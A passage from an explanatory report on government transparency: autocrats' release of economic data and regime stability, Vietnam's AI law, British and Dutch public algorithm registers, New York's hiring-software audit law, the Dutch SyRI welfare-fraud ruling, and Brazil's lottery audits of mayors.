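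Peter Lorentzen makes a related argument about censorship in China. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland's *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* (2018) describes both as theories in which a regime leaves some of the monitoring of its lower officials to the media. A ruler can allow some reporting and censor the rest. Chinese censors usually tolerate criticism but delete calls to organise, which fits the condition because a story about a corrupt county official has a high *G* and a call to protest about it has a high Δ*p*. The same reasoning may explain why Beijing publishes air pollution readings but not a full record of its courts.

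Selective censorship has its own drawback, because readers can learn from what is missing. If a newspaper usually reports the harvest and one year prints nothing about it, people may assume the harvest failed. They may also discount good news from a government they know to be censoring bad news. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) models a dictator who survives by convincing the public that the government is competent. Citizens judge this partly by their own living standards, which censors can't hide. The dictator can also spend money on propaganda, on the police, or on buying the support of well-informed people who might otherwise speak out.

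### Economic data and the fall of autocrats

Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland measure governments' release of economic data with an index that covers 125 countries from 1980 to 2010. For 240 economic and social variables, such as trade or unemployment, the index records whether each government's figures appear in the World Bank's main database. A statistical model gives more weight to variables that best predict whether a country reports the others. The World Bank removes figures that it considers questionable, so a government can't score well by reporting obviously false figures.

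Few citizens read the World Bank's database. The index is meant as a proxy for how much reliable economic information reaches the press and the public.

In the theory behind the research, people's willingness to protest depends on what they believe about one another. Suppose 600 of a town's 1,000 residents blame the government for a bad economy, and a protest needs 500 people to succeed. If each of the 600 thinks only 100 others agree, they all stay home. An official report that output fell by 8% may only confirm what they suspected, but each of them now knows that the others have seen it too, so a protest looks more likely to succeed.

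Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2015), in *Transparency, Protest, and Autocratic Instability*, found that this kind of disclosure is associated with a higher risk of losing power. Of the 137 autocratic regimes they examined, 30 fell to a mass revolt or gave way to democracy. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with a 40% to 50% higher risk of either outcome in any given year, equivalent to an annual risk of almost 3% rather than 2%.

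With only 30 cases, the estimate is uncertain. Chance alone would produce a result this strong between 5% and 17% of the time, depending on which other factors the researchers adjusted for. The evidence on protest itself is clearer. Autocracies that disclosed more had more general strikes and more demonstrations against the government, but no more assassinations or guerrilla wars. This fits the theory, because strikes and demonstrations need large numbers of people to act together.

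The same researchers report the opposite relationship under democracy in *Transparency, Protest and Democratic Stability* (2018). Voters who see bad economic news can replace the government at the next election, so they have less reason to bring it down through protest.

### Protection from rivals inside the regime

*Why do Autocrats Disclose?* suggests that autocrats disclose information, even if doing so makes an uprising more likely, because the threat of an uprising also frightens their rivals. A coup shows the public that the regime is divided, so generals or ministers who remove the leader may lose everything in an uprising.

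In a simplified version of their model, the leader takes 60% of the regime's wealth and the rivals share 40%. A successful coup would give the rivals the leader's 60%, but it would also double the risk of an uprising that overthrows them all.

If there is no risk of an uprising, the rivals gain from a coup, because 60 is more than 40. If the leader publishes enough economic data to raise the risk to 25%, rivals who stay loyal can expect 75% of 40, which is 30. Rivals who stage a coup face a 50% risk, so they can expect half of 60, which is also 30. At any higher risk of an uprising, they do better to stay loyal.

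An entrenched leader needs less of this protection. If a coup would triple the risk of an uprising, a starting risk of about 14% is enough to deter the rivals. The model therefore predicts that leaders who are secure against their own elite will disclose less, while new leaders will disclose more. (Real risks are much lower than those in the example.)

The data support the first part of this. A one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with a 35% to 40% lower risk of a coup. For one type of regime, the chance that a coup would remove a new leader within a year was about 3.25% in the more secretive countries and 1.75% in the more open ones. These estimates are imprecise. In one set of results, the data are reasonably compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 3% to 58%.

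A leader's interests can therefore differ from the regime's. Under the earlier condition, protection from a coup counts as an extra benefit for the leader but not for the rest of the elite. The leader may publish economic data even when secrecy would keep the regime in power longer.

### Whether disclosure caused the unrest

These cross-country results are all correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A government that already faces discontent might release more data to calm people down, and then fall anyway. Hollyer and colleagues reply that if leaders use disclosure this way, it clearly doesn't work very well, since protest is more common where they disclose more. This reply is only partly convincing, because disclosure could slightly reduce unrest in countries that were heading for a great deal of it, and the data would still show more protest where there is more disclosure.

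Coups are less common where disclosure is higher. This is evidence against the idea that weakness leads governments both to give in to demands for data and to collapse, since weak governments should be more vulnerable to coups as well.

Differences between countries are harder to deal with. The index varies about four times as much across all the data as within a typical country over time. The results therefore depend heavily on comparing countries that differ in many other ways, such as a secretive oil monarchy and a relatively open military government. Publishing good statistics also takes trained staff and money. The researchers adjust for income per person and argue that capable states should be less likely to collapse, which would hide some of the effect rather than exaggerate it. But income is a rough measure of what a government's statisticians can do.

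The researchers took their counts of strikes and demonstrations from the *New York Times*, whose reporters may miss more protests in closed countries. After the researchers adjusted for press freedom, the link with strikes and demonstrations remained, but an apparent link with riots disappeared.

These studies also measure survival and not control. A government could publish its inflation rate every month and learn nothing about a corrupt county.

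### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam's AI rules rely at least partly on disclosure to the state. The country's first AI law took effect on 1 March 2026, according to VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a translation on the government's news site. Companies must classify each AI system as high, medium or low risk before release. The Shiv's *Vietnam’s Law on Artificial Intelligence* explains that they must then notify the science ministry of medium- and high-risk systems through a national portal linked to a national database. In July 2026, Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026) reported that a decree had put 46 systems in the high-risk category.

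The law provides for some public disclosure too. It prohibits concealing information that a company has a duty to publish or explain, according to the law firm Viet An Law. It is less clear how much of the national database the public can read. The Shiv notes that the law doesn't say how officials will check whether a company has classified its system correctly. Systems already in use have 12 to 18 months to comply, depending on the field, according to LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), so there has been little time to see how the law works in practice.

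Some entries would be much riskier to publish than others. A list of companies that sell software for reading X-rays is unlikely to cause protests, but a list of subjects that a chatbot must avoid would show millions of people what the government wants to hide, and each of them would know that the others had seen it.

Publication could also make companies less candid with the ministry. A hospital supplier might report privately that its software had missed tumours, but describe the fault more vaguely if patients and competitors could read the report. The ministry could reduce this problem by collecting detailed reports in private and publishing a shorter account of each fault, but patients would then have to trust it to include what they need to know.

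## Public algorithm registers in Britain and the Netherlands

Britain and the Netherlands have public registers where public bodies describe their own algorithms. In both countries, a body can still use an algorithm it leaves off the register. These registers therefore depend heavily on outside readers, unlike China's filing system.

### From a published entry to a changed system

A register can hold an agency to account in five steps. The agency publishes an entry, and someone outside the agency reads it and finds a fault. The reader then takes the fault to a body with power over the agency, such as a court or parliament, and the agency changes the system or stops using it.

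Suppose a city uses software to choose which benefit claimants to investigate, and the software treats a recent change of address as suspicious. A campaigner reads this in the city's register entry and realises the software will pick out women who have fled violent partners. The campaigner tells a councillor, and the council makes the city remove the factor. If the entry had described the software only as a tool for checking data, the campaigner would not have known about the factor.

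A register can lead to very few corrections even if each step from publication to correction works fairly often. Suppose public bodies run 100 faulty systems and publish entries for 50 of them. Skilled readers have time to check 10 of these entries, find faults in 4, and complain about each. If 2 of the complaints reach a body with the power to act, and 1 of those leads to a change, only one of the 100 systems is fixed. Publishing the other 50 entries wouldn't help if readers still had time for only 10.

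Readers of the registers seem to have little time. The Dutch data protection authority's *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* warned that elected representatives, ombudsmen and the media have limited capacity to scrutinise public AI.

### The British standard

The British government launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 as a template that public bodies could fill in and publish. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, and tools that interact directly with the public. The official *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives two examples: software that scores people to help decide whether they can get benefits, and a chatbot on a local authority's website.

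Registered tools don't have to be advanced. Pi and colleagues found that about 10% of them sort cases by fixed rules. Tools for purely internal work are generally exempt, but departments can register them, and one has published an entry for a chatbot that answers its staff's questions about human resources.

Each record has two tiers, the first for people without technical knowledge and the second for experts in civil society, universities and the media, as Data in Government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021) explains. Tier 1 briefly describes what the tool does and why the public body uses it. Tier 2 covers the tool's technical specifications, data and procurement, as well as its risks and how the body reduces them, according to the Open Government Partnership.

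During the pilot, the government published only tier 1 and intended to share tier 2 on request. It now publishes both by default, so journalists no longer have to guess which tools are worth asking about. Public bodies can still withhold sensitive information on grounds similar to those in freedom of information law.

Few bodies published anything while the standard was voluntary, and the register had fewer than ten records in 2022. In February 2024 the government made the standard compulsory for central departments and some arm's-length public bodies. The register had about 80 records by 2025. The government only encourages the rest of the public sector to publish, according to its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. Without a count of the tools that should be registered, we can't tell whether 80 records cover most of them or a small fraction.

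A senior official in each organisation is responsible for keeping its records accurate and up to date. Pi and colleagues think the lack of outside enforcement is partly because the standard applies only to public bodies, which the government expects to follow its internal rules. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2022 that a reliable register would need regular reviews and a penalty for missing or incomplete entries. The government later made publication compulsory but added neither.

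The campaign group Open Rights Group still describes the public sector's adoption of AI as opaque and unaccountable in *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated* (2026). Members of parliament from three parties supported its call for regulation.

### A domestic-abuse tool with a missing assessment

In 2022 Hampshire and Thames Valley Police published an entry for DARAT, a tool to help officers grade the risk of further domestic abuse. If such a tool scores a dangerous case too low, officers may leave a victim without protection.

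The entry explains the tool's purpose, describes the data behind it and lists 46 risk factors, so a reader could ask whether any of these might stand in for race or poverty. But it contains no assessment of the tool's potential impact on people. The police said they would provide one before deployment. When Pi and colleagues examined the entry in 2025, the police had neither added the assessment nor updated their plans for the tool.

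The police had put DARAT on hold. Pi and colleagues could establish this only from *Automated Racism*, a 2025 Amnesty International UK report on police algorithms. The police may not have broken their promise, since they had only said they would publish the assessment before using the tool. But someone relying on the register could have believed that DARAT was about to be used.

The standard's rules do little to prevent this kind of gap. Organisations should update a record after a substantive change, such as moving a pilot into full use or training the tool on new data, but they decide which changes are substantive and have no fixed deadline. The standard was also entirely voluntary when the police published the entry, and the 2024 requirement covers central government rather than local forces.

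In this case the police published an entry, outsiders read it, and they noticed that the assessment was missing, which completed the first three steps of the chain. The fourth step failed because no body was responsible for making the police add the assessment. The pause isn't evidence that the register worked, because the police didn't mention it in the entry, let alone link it to a reader's complaint.

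Amnesty used register entries to investigate the government's algorithms, and Pi and colleagues cite this as an example of a civil society group using the register. Amnesty still needed information from elsewhere to describe what had happened to DARAT.

### The Amsterdam and national Dutch registers

Amsterdam opened a public algorithm register in 2020, two years before the Dutch government did. The city's algorithms help it handle reports of litter, check parking and detect illegal holiday rentals, according to Computer Weekly. A mistake about a rental could matter much more to a resident than a mistake about litter, since it could lead the city to investigate their home.

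The Netherlands opened its national register on 21 December 2022, according to Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group. The register followed a scandal in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Any public body can publish its algorithms on the register but is not required to.

The register has grown quickly. It had 675 entries at the start of 2025, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,034 entries in July 2025 and 1,421 in April 2026, an average increase of 43 a month. The interior ministry's target for 2026 is 1,600 entries, according to NL Digital Government, a government website. At the same rate of growth, the register would reach that target around September.

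| | British standard | Dutch national register |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | November 2021 | December 2022 |
| Who must publish | Central departments and some related bodies, since February 2024 | Nobody |
| Entries | About 80 by 2025 | 1,421 in April 2026 |
| Penalty for a missing entry | None | None |

The voluntary Dutch register is therefore many times larger than the compulsory British one. Much of the difference comes from local government, since municipalities supplied 662 of the 1,074 entries that Bits of Freedom counted in September 2025. But the other 412 entries were still about five times the British total, so compulsion clearly isn't the only thing that determines a register's size. (Dutch bodies may also register simpler tools, in which case the totals exaggerate the difference in openness.)

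Even a large register can omit most of the systems it should list. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested. Only 5%, about 22, were in the register, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The Court of Audit also found that the government had not properly assessed the dangers of around half of the systems. The register has roughly doubled since then, so its coverage has probably improved.

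That December, Open State Foundation's *Overheid nog steeds niet transparant over algoritmes* (2024) called the government's promise of a complete register in 2025 unachievable. The foundation, which campaigns for open government, said public bodies treated transparency as a risk rather than a core value and looked to one another for leadership. Members of parliament were also unhappy with how little the register contained, which a motion addressed in a February 2025 debate recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Inzet algoritmes en data-ethiek binnen de rijksoverheid* (2025).

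Dutch public bodies have no legal duty to publish their algorithms, and parliament cannot force them to, according to an explanation of a proposed law published on Internetconsultatie.nl, the Dutch government's consultation website. According to the Algorithm Register, a legal duty will come.

### What Dutch entries leave out

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, called its December 2025 review of the register *From Pinnacle of Transparency to Puzzle of Paperwork*. Government auditors have since measured some of the register's gaps at the government's request. They tested the quality and completeness of 37 entries from ten national organisations, according to *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026), a report on Gemeente.nu, a news site for municipalities.

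The organisations had almost always completed the administrative fields properly, but they did much worse on the fields a critic would need. The impact assessment field was empty in two-thirds of the entries, and outsiders couldn't follow a third of the entries at all. When asked to describe the considerations behind using the algorithm, organisations wrote almost entirely about its advantages.

Dutch Customs published an entry in the Algorithm Register for software that helps it choose goods to inspect. The entry listed the software as "impactful", but the field for an impact assessment was blank. A reader can't tell whether Customs did no assessment or did one and left it out. An importer who suspects that the software unfairly targets certain companies would have to ask Customs, and might learn nothing beyond what is in the entry.

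The sample covered only ten national organisations, so municipal entries could be better or worse. All ten had chosen to take part, so organisations that publish nothing may have even weaker records.

### How faults came to light

Dutch auditors, courts and researchers found faults in government algorithms before the national register existed. A court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, in 2020. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit examined the systems themselves, which gave it access to much more than a public register entry would. It also warned that switching off an algorithm can be risky, because the government relies on algorithms to make millions of decisions.

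Another warning concerned Oxrec, an algorithm that the Dutch probation service uses to assess risk. In 2020 researchers told the justice ministry that Oxrec's use of postcodes could indirectly lead to ethnic profiling, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). Westerik, who answered questions about the system on the television programme *Nieuwsuur*, said the ministry took the warning "very seriously" but that there had been enough scientific evidence to treat neighbourhood and income as relevant. Westerik could not rule out that the system had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought this very unlikely.

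These cases predate the register, so they aren't evidence against it, but they suggest which faults it could reveal. If an entry for Oxrec had listed postcodes among the inputs, any reader could have raised the researchers' objection. To find a mistake in the calculations, a reader would need access to the software, or at least to its results.

A more recent case does count against the register. Since 2022 the Dutch benefits agency has used an algorithm called *Persoonlijk begeleiden* ("personal guidance") to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. Staff then offer to help them report changes in their income or living situation before they build up a large debt. By June 2024 more than 1,800 parents had accepted, most of whom the algorithm had identified.

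In May 2025 the Court of Audit reported serious flaws. Staff who helped parents took notes on their conversations, and colleagues responsible for detecting abuse could read those notes. A parent who admitted to a helper that they had forgotten to report a pay rise could therefore have been giving information to a fraud investigator.

*Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (Dagblad010, 2026), citing the newspaper *de Volkskrant*, reports that the agency was still using the algorithm in December 2026 and had not registered it. Parents couldn't look up how the algorithm worked, so the first step of the chain had failed. But the auditors had already found the fault and made it public without a register entry, and the agency kept using the algorithm. An agency that continues after criticism from the national audit office might also continue after a campaigner finds the same problem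 in a register.

The agency may have good reason to keep finding parents who need help, and it could continue the programme for that purpose without letting fraud investigators read the notes.

### Theatre or useful discipline

Critics describe many registers as "transparency theatre", meaning that they look open but don't enable anyone to understand or challenge the systems. Pi and colleagues cite *Dutch comfort*, a 2022 article by Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen that makes a similar criticism of municipal registers. Such a register could be worse than none, because earlier research has found that transparency can give people unwarranted trust in a system.

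Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, discusses critics' claim that governments disclose only politically harmless algorithms. The unregistered benefits algorithm is consistent with this claim, but the Customs entry shows that agencies register some enforcement tools. Nieuwenhuizen also reports that watchdogs don't find the registers useful. This is a serious problem for the accountability chain, because watchdogs are among the readers most likely to find a fault and know whom to tell.

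Defenders reply that much of the benefit comes before anyone reads an entry. To write one, an agency has to find out which algorithms it uses, decide who is responsible for them and explain them in plain language. The Dutch justice ministry, for example, set up a project group in 2023 to help its organisations through five phases: putting the subject on the agenda, making an inventory, documenting the algorithms, publishing them and making registration routine. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the group also helps staff write entries that people with an intermediate knowledge of Dutch can understand.

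The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets, a regulator, told NL Digital Government that the national register had prompted it to update and expand its internal list of algorithms. It publishes the most important ones but withholds some details that could undermine its supervision of companies. A company that knew exactly what triggered an investigation could learn to avoid the trigger without behaving any better.

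Officials also say that registration makes project teams discuss whether to use an algorithm at all. One official, Kalayciyan, told NL Digital Government that a technology can be possible and legal but still not a good idea. These discussions could stop a bad project before the public hears of it, so counting only the systems that agencies withdrew after a complaint would miss some of a register's effect.

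These accounts are weak evidence because they come from officials on a government website. The regulator's account is somewhat more convincing because it implies that the regulator's own list had been incomplete. Nieuwenhuizen also thinks registers may discipline the organisations that use them.

The government auditors' findings are less encouraging. If writing an entry made officials think hard about an algorithm, they should have been able to name some disadvantages. In a separate study of eight national organisations, the auditors found that six had barely known about the government's guide to the rules on algorithms. Only three could largely show that their algorithm complied with data protection law. That study didn't test whether registration had helped, so it doesn't refute the defenders. But it suggests that any discipline registration has imposed so far has been limited.

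Researchers could measure the effect of compulsory registration in Britain by comparing how many impact assessments departments completed, and how many tools they withdrew, before and after the 2024 mandate. Public bodies that the mandate didn't cover could serve as a comparison group. If registration disciplines agencies, the departments should have improved more than those bodies, even where nobody complained about an entry.

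An authoritarian government could want the same discipline and might not need a public website to get it, because an agency also has to list its algorithms to fill in a private form for a ministry.

Five of the ten organisations that the Dutch auditors examined had no procedure for registering algorithms they bought from other companies, and it wasn't always clear whether the developer or the user should register them. Either kind of government would still need to solve this problem, because a minister who relied on the register could otherwise miss software that an agency uses every day.

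## Audits and forced disclosure in New York, The Hague and Brazil

Compulsory disclosure doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. New York City requires employers to audit some of their hiring software and publish the results, but few audits have appeared and the city has done little to check them. A Dutch court in The Hague stopped a system for detecting welfare fraud, largely because the government kept so much of it secret. Brazil's federal government sent auditors to towns chosen by lottery, and some corrupt mayors seem to have lost their jobs because of the reports, which also seem to have reduced later corruption.

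### How New York measures bias

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) set 5 July 2023 as the start of enforcement. The law covers software that plays a large part in deciding whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test every year whether its results differ by sex, race or ethnicity. The employer must also post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the software.

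The main result of each audit is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group that the software selects divided by the share for the most selected group. If the software advances 60 of 200 male applicants (30%) and 36 of 150 female applicants (24%), the impact ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8.

American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the software without breaking this law, though it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

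The ratio can also mislead when applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose another 50 people apply for the same job without stating their sex, and all of them are women. The table shows how far off the ratio could be, depending on what the software did with them.

| The 50 other applicants | Women advanced | Men advanced | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the audit | 36 of 150 (24%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.8, for women |
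| All women, all rejected | 36 of 200 (18%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.6, for women |
| All women, all advanced | 86 of 200 (43%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.7, for men |

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was missing. Where the audits gave enough information to calculate a range, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the missing applicants had belonged to one group, which is unlikely. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

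Some hiring software gives each applicant a score instead of selecting anyone. The auditor then compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may not be the cutoff the employer uses. For example, 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women might score above the median, giving a ratio of 1, meaning equal rates. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25, but the published audit would not show this.

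An audit may not use data from the employer's own applicants. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same software, and use test data when there isn't enough real data. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that used randomly generated scores, which can't show how the software treats real people.

### Why a missing audit proves so little

Five months after enforcement began, 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker might. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%), according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024).

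These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have posted an audit where the students couldn't find it. An employer can also decide that the law doesn't apply to its software, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

Suppose two banks buy the same program to rank job applicants. One gives the ranking more weight than anything else, so it needs an audit. The other gives the ranking and the interview equal weight, so it doesn't. An outsider can't tell which bank is which, and a bank could avoid an audit by claiming to weigh the two equally. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it hasn't.

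Employers with poor results also have a reason to keep them private. A published audit might help someone bring a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost much more than the fine for a violation. The fine can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but if the chance of having to pay it in full is 1%, the expected cost is only about $5,500.

This may help explain why the first published audits looked so good. Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found, 96% were above 0.8. In the larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are compatible because an audit with many ratios above 0.8 and only one below it counts towards the 53%. Neither figure is good evidence about employers that published nothing.

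Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using the software in response to the law, even though the city wasn't enforcing it. Applicants may not have benefited, because human recruiters can also discriminate and nobody has to publish an audit of them.

### A regulator that missed most of the problems

New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP relied on complaints from the public, but many complaints never reached it. When the state auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, operators misdirected 75% of them.

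DCWP also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped it judge the audits.

Candidates can't easily do this work themselves. They don't know whether an employer's software falls under the law, and the law gives them no right to sue. There is also no central collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching company websites and found that some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Anyone checking whether the software had become fairer would need both audits.

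China's 2026 guidelines on gig work also require platforms to audit their algorithms, but they don't clearly give riders a right to see the results. New York made audit results public but gave readers no way to force a change, so enforcement depended almost entirely on the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

DCWP agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to train its staff, send complaints to the right place and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their software. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a note to the law firm's clients, describes a department with more money and staff that is enforcing rules more aggressively under its new commissioner, Sam Levine. DCWP enforces many other rules, though, so it may not devote much of that effort to hiring software.

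### The Dutch system that nobody outside could check

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (System Risk Indication), helped Dutch authorities decide whom to investigate for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. It could combine 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, property, housing and benefits. When it found a suspicious pattern in someone's data, the social affairs ministry could send a "risk report" on that person to the participating authorities.

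The government described the method only in general terms. SyRI gave points for certain indicators, with more points for less common ones, and selected people whose total passed a threshold. If, for example, the threshold were 10 and SyRI gave 6 points for being registered at two addresses and 5 for having an undeclared bank account, a person with both would become a suspect. If the second address were a clerical error, that person would have good reason to object, but would first need to know that the address had counted against them.

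The authorities didn't have to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a risk report about them, so most people had no way to know. They could ask to see the register of reports, but they would have needed some reason to suspect they were in it.

This made it important that organisations could sue on other people's behalf. In March 2018 a coalition sued the Dutch state. It included the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, two privacy and civil rights groups, a group protecting the privacy of psychotherapists' clients, a national council representing benefit recipients, and two writers. The trade union confederation FNV joined later. The court ruled that the claims of the council and the two writers were inadmissible, but the case went ahead on the other groups' claims.

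Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, also sent the court a brief. It warned that SyRI threatened the human rights of the poorest people in particular, according to the American Society of International Law.

### How the court treated the state's secrecy

The state refused to disclose SyRI's risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could change their behaviour to avoid detection. This concern was reasonable, because an earlier Dutch project had checked benefit claimants' living arrangements against their water use, and a claimant who knew this could have left a tap running.

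But the state also wanted the court to accept its account of SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing records. In The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judges said they couldn't assess this account without the model or other verifiable information. They accepted, as a working assumption, that SyRI wasn't using self-learning software at the time, but noted that the law would have allowed it to.

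The court then asked whether the law behind SyRI struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life, as Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires. It agreed with the state that fraud was a serious problem, and it didn't require proof that SyRI was effective. But SyRI had been used only in neighbourhoods that the authorities considered problem areas, and the judges saw a risk that it would connect fraud with poverty or an immigrant background. The state said it had safeguards against mistakes, but the court couldn't tell whether they were adequate because the model was secret.

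The court ruled that the SyRI law lacked the safeguards needed to justify such a large intrusion into people's lives. Also, no independent body reviewed each project before the authorities combined their data. The court therefore held that the provisions on SyRI were not binding on the groups that won the case or the people they represented. It did not conclude that SyRI discriminated against anyone.

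In The Hague, the Dutch state had to justify its intrusion into private life, so its refusal to explain SyRI weakened its case. This gave the state a reason to be more open. Employers have no such reason under New York's law, because one with no published audit can usually carry on unless outsiders can prove that it needed one, and they can't.

The judgment didn't make SyRI transparent, however. The coalition had also asked for the risk models, but the court declined to order their release, partly because there was another court procedure for such requests. The court objected to a secret model only when no other legal safeguards compensated for the secrecy, so a future system might be allowed to keep its model secret if, for example, independent experts could inspect it in private.

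The case also depended on information that was already public. The coalition knew about SyRI because parliament had passed a law on it, the government announced each project in its official gazette, and ministers had answered questions about it. A system that appeared in no law or announcement would have been much harder to challenge. The case also required a court that could set legislation aside, which Chinese courts cannot do.

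### Brazil's lottery for auditing mayors

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing towns by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. It held the draws alongside the national lottery and invited journalists, political parties and civic groups to watch. Almost all of the country's roughly 5,500 municipalities were eligible, except the largest cities.

A team of roughly 10 to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each town. They checked accounts, inspected building projects and listened to residents' complaints. In São Francisco do Conde, they found that the town had paid a company 5 million reais for a road that should have cost about 1 million. The company had no construction experience and had paid another firm 1.8 million to do the work. Investigators later found that the company hired by the town had given the mayor's family an apartment.

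The federal government sent each report to prosecutors, the national audit court and the town's legislature. It also posted a summary online and gave it to the media.

*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan 2008) used the lottery to study how these reports affected the October 2004 elections. It compared 168 first-term mayors whose towns were audited before the vote with 205 whose towns were audited afterwards. It counted fraud in public contracts, diverted money and inflated prices as corruption. Because every town was eventually audited, the study could compare mayors who were equally corrupt but differed in whether their voters could have known about it before the election.

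On average, mayors audited before the election were 3.6 percentage points less likely to win re-election, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this average combines good and bad reports. Among mayors audited before the election, about 53% of those with no violations won re-election, compared with about 20% of those with three violations. Among mayors audited afterwards, the rate was close to 40% regardless of how corrupt they were. So voters seem to have punished mayors who were more corrupt than expected and rewarded some who were less corrupt.

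The size of the punishment is uncertain. In the researchers' preferred model, a report published before the election reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 points if it found two violations and about 14 points if it found three. This result is only weakly significant, even though the model leaves out 11 towns with more than five violations. When those towns are included, the same kind of model gives a smaller effect that could be due to chance. A more flexible model of all the towns gives a drop of almost 18 points at three violations.

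### The role of local radio

Few people in small Brazilian towns read newspapers, and most towns had no local television. Local AM radio stations were the main source of political news, and many had phone-in shows where listeners complained about poor services or corruption. The table shows how an audit report published before the election changed a mayor's chance of re-election, according to the model of all 373 towns.

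| What the auditors found | No local station | One local station |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | −5.9 points | +17 points |
| Three violations | −3.7 points | −16.1 points |

Radio hurt corrupt mayors and also helped honest ones. Both estimates for towns with a station are imprecise, since chance alone would produce effects that large about 9% of the time. There is stronger statistical evidence for the general pattern that each extra violation hurt a mayor more where there were more stations.

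Radio is a plausible but unproven explanation for the pattern, because the lottery decided which towns had an audit before the election but not which had a radio station. Towns with a station might also have had better-organised opposition parties, for example. Ferraz and Finan adjusted for differences in education, income, population density, political competition and the presence of a judge, and the pattern remained. They also found no similar effect for newspapers or television.

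They had no direct evidence that voters heard about the reports, although newspapers described politicians using them. In Viçosa, in the state of Alagoas, the mayor's opponent publicised a damaging report with pamphlets and a large television screen in the town centre. The mayor lost by 200 votes and blamed the auditors.

### Less corruption after an audit

Removing a corrupt mayor doesn't necessarily reduce corruption, because the next mayor may be no better. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Ferraz and Finan therefore studied what later audits found. Their data covered 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, according to a summary in IDP's *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?*. Some municipalities had been drawn in the lottery more than once, so the researchers could compare them with municipalities facing their first audit.

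They estimated that an earlier audit reduced later corruption by about 8% and made legal action against corruption about 20% more likely. Using a model of how mayors weigh the risks, they concluded that most of the reduction came from fear of punishments other than losing an election, such as prosecution.

An 8% reduction leaves most of the corruption in place, but it came from one visit by a small team. The result also suggests that prosecutors were a more important audience than voters. Prosecutors received the same reports and could punish a mayor who had won re-election or wasn't allowed to run again.

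An authoritarian government could also hold an audit lottery and send the reports to prosecutors, but this would deter mayors only if they believed their political connections couldn't protect them. Ferraz and Finan found no sign that Brazilian auditors were more lenient with mayors from the president's or the state governor's party. In China, by contrast, officials could stop the Zero Trust system that was investigating them, and some local governments reportedly switched it off.

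### The experiments that found little effect on voters

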